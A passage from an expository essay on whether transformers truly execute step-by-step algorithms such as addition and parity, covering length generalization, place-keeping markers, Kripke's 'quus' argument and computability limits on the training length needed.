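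| Right update, faulty addressing | works | works if each match is unique | wrong at once if the look-up uses distance; correct up to the trained length if it uses rank | jumps where the look-up breaks |
| Execution with slips | little change | little change | as accurate as on short strings | low and constant at every length |

The first two columns of predictions favour faulty addressing, although a new layout may lead a network to learn a new method. Anil and colleagues observed wrong early steps, which count against both slips and a rule tied to absolute positions. The attribution map by Ebrahimi and colleagues, which became scrambled only after the 20th output, is less decisive. Both a rule limited to 20 steps and a general update with a look-up by rank would produce this pattern.

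Wrong entries can help separate these cases. A model with a limited rule gives an answer that would be right for a shortened version of the problem, as the three-digit adder did, while a model with faulty addressing gives one that would be right if some items had changed places. For example, a parity model that always reads 20 tokens back, given a 40-bit string, would start by writing a correct scratchpad for the second half. An experimenter could check for this without looking inside the network. The Google DeepMind team saw something similar in unmarked sums, where models added digits next to the correct ones. Editing a written parity, as described earlier, can show that a model never executed the steps.

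Real models can also fail in ways that match none of the rows. For instance, the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found fits neither a constant rate of slips nor a loss of place.

### Success on long inputs

The converse inference, from success at length to execution, is no safer. Barman and colleagues tested it by giving models an addition rule that works on four registers: the two numbers, a carry and the output so far. Each call adds the last digits and the carry, puts the resulting digit at the front of the output and removes the digits it has used. For 47 + 38, the registers go through these states:

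| Call | First number | Second number | Carry | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 47 | 38 | 0 | |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85 |

The models had to write every state and then the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it wrote the whole sequence of states correctly in only 24 of those 90. It may have used the rule more often than that, since one miscopied register makes the sequence wrong even if the model calculated properly. But a correct sum is weak evidence that the model used the rule, because a large model can probably add five-digit numbers in other ways.

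The same model did much better on geometry problems that came with an explicit criterion, such as a test for whether three points lie on a line, and nearly all its correct answers to these problems had sound derivations. So whether a model follows a stated rule can vary with the task.

Testing on longer inputs doesn't always expose a shortcut. Some of Zhou and colleagues' models with index hints solved longer random sums using a shortcut that failed only on long chains of carries, which are rare in random sums of any length.

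A model whose rule works only up to a certain length can also pass a long test if the test stays within that length. The main position-coupling experiments had only enough position numbers for 200 digits, so near-perfect scores at that length are equally consistent with the model having learned addition in general or only addition of up to 200 digits.

Success on longer inputs is stronger evidence that the model executed the steps when the test includes rare cases chosen because likely shortcuts would get them wrong. It is stronger still when editing the written steps has the effects it should have under the algorithm.

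### When the designer keeps the place

Much of the evidence for faulty addressing comes from models that were given help. The objection to position coupling, that the designer has supplied part of the algorithm, also applies to markers. If the objection is right, the improved models execute only the rest of the algorithm.

Part of the reply is again that the model improved without being given any of the arithmetic. Barman and colleagues make this point about an Abacus-style encoding they tested on Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained on sums of up to 20 digits. The encoding raised accuracy at 23 and 24 digits from zero to 34.2%, although it supplies neither the carries nor a rule for updating a column. They add that the remaining errors show that aligning the digits is not enough to give the model a reliable procedure.

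A stronger reply is that models can do some of the place-keeping themselves. The model of Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote its own markers, for example. Models that write such markers or index hints move from one item to the next without outside help during the run, much as a clerk keeps track with a pencil.

The models did not discover how to keep their place, because people devised the scheme and put the markers in the input. But a model can execute a procedure it did not discover, just as a clerk who was taught to tick off each column is executing the procedure, including the ticks. The human-supplied markers are therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that a transformer can work out the whole algorithm from plain examples than to the claim that it executes the steps in a marked text. The objection also doesn't settle what a model does when the text has no marks.

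### Addition and its rivals

Even a perfect score on every training example cannot settle which rule a learner has acquired. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point in 1982 with an invented operation called "quus". Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Everything they have done fits addition, but it also fits this rule:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

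The two rules give different answers to 68 + 57, and nothing in the person's past sums favours 125 over 5. Barman and colleagues apply the argument to language models, with training data in place of past sums.

The three-digit adder of Xu and colleagues is a real example of such a rival. Its formula agrees with addition on every sum in its training data and differs on every longer one. If a model learns the general rule, something besides the examples must have favoured that rule. In the theory that Kraus and colleagues use, the learner explicitly prefers simple models among those that fit the data. In practice, the layout, the position encoding or the random starting values can favour the general rule, as with the sorting models in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*.

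One might hope that examples of sufficient length would exclude all the rivals. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, ask how long they would have to be. For programs of size at most *c*, let *L*(*P*, *Q*) be the length of the shortest input on which the programs *P* and *Q* give different answers, and define

*f*(*c*) = the largest value of *L*(*P*, *Q*) over all pairs that ever differ.

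A learner that knows the size limit and sees every input up to length *f*(*c*) with its correct answer can exclude every wrong rule. But Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute an upper bound on *f*(*c*) for C-RASP, the counting language from the theory of scratchpads, even for programs with only two levels of counting. The same holds for the idealized transformers that match C-RASP.

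The proof constructs a program that accepts a string only if it encodes a whole-number solution to a given equation. If the smallest solution is enormous, the program gives the same answers as one that rejects everything, until the strings are long enough to encode that solution. Anyone who could calculate how long the examples must be to tell the two programs apart could therefore decide whether any such equation has a solution, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can do that.

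The result is better for transformers with fixed numerical precision, which include those on real hardware. The training length they need has a computable limit, but that limit grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case the learner needs a string that long. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also gives computable bounds for such models and leaves training by gradient descent to future work. These worst-case results don't imply that learning parity or addition requires extremely long examples, but they do show that no general calculation for the broader class can confirm that a given training length was enough.

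Kripke's argument applies to people as much as to transformers, so it gives no special reason to deny that transformers execute rules. One difference is that researchers can run a network on 68 + 57, or on a 300-digit sum, and see what its parameters produce, but this shows only what the network does. If it writes a wrong parity at step 21, the parameters alone don't determine whether that is a slip in following a general rule or the correct output of a limited one. "Slip" is a fair description when the errors are irregular and disappear once an obstacle is gone, but "limited rule" is better when they follow a formula, as in the three-digit sums.

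### What a correct scratchpad licenses one to infer

Turing also considered a clerk who does one step at a sitting, writes a note explaining how to continue, and then forgets everything. The note and the symbols on the paper completely determine the next step. A language model meets this condition automatically if the surrounding program always picks the most probable token. The text so far then determines the next token, so anyone can stop the run and resume it from the text.

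This means the text contains everything needed to continue, but it describes the computation accurately only if each entry also depends on earlier entries in the way the stated rule requires.

A perfect scratchpad for 40 bits shows that the network has some dependable method, since the chance of guessing all 40 parities correctly is about one in a trillion, but it doesn't identify the method. If editing the written entries changes the later ones as the rule predicts, one can infer that the model uses those entries on inputs of that kind and length. Longer inputs need a separate test, because the look-up may change or fail there. Another model that writes the same text also needs its own test, because it may depend less on the written states, as one of Zhang and colleagues' models did.

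A scratchpad that ends in a wrong answer can be a more accurate record of the model's computation than one that ends in a right answer. When Rahmani's code world model wrote a wrong command and then applied it correctly, its final values were wrong, but the text showed how it had reached them. In many of Qwen3-32B's five-digit sums, the total was correct, but the states written before it could not have produced it.
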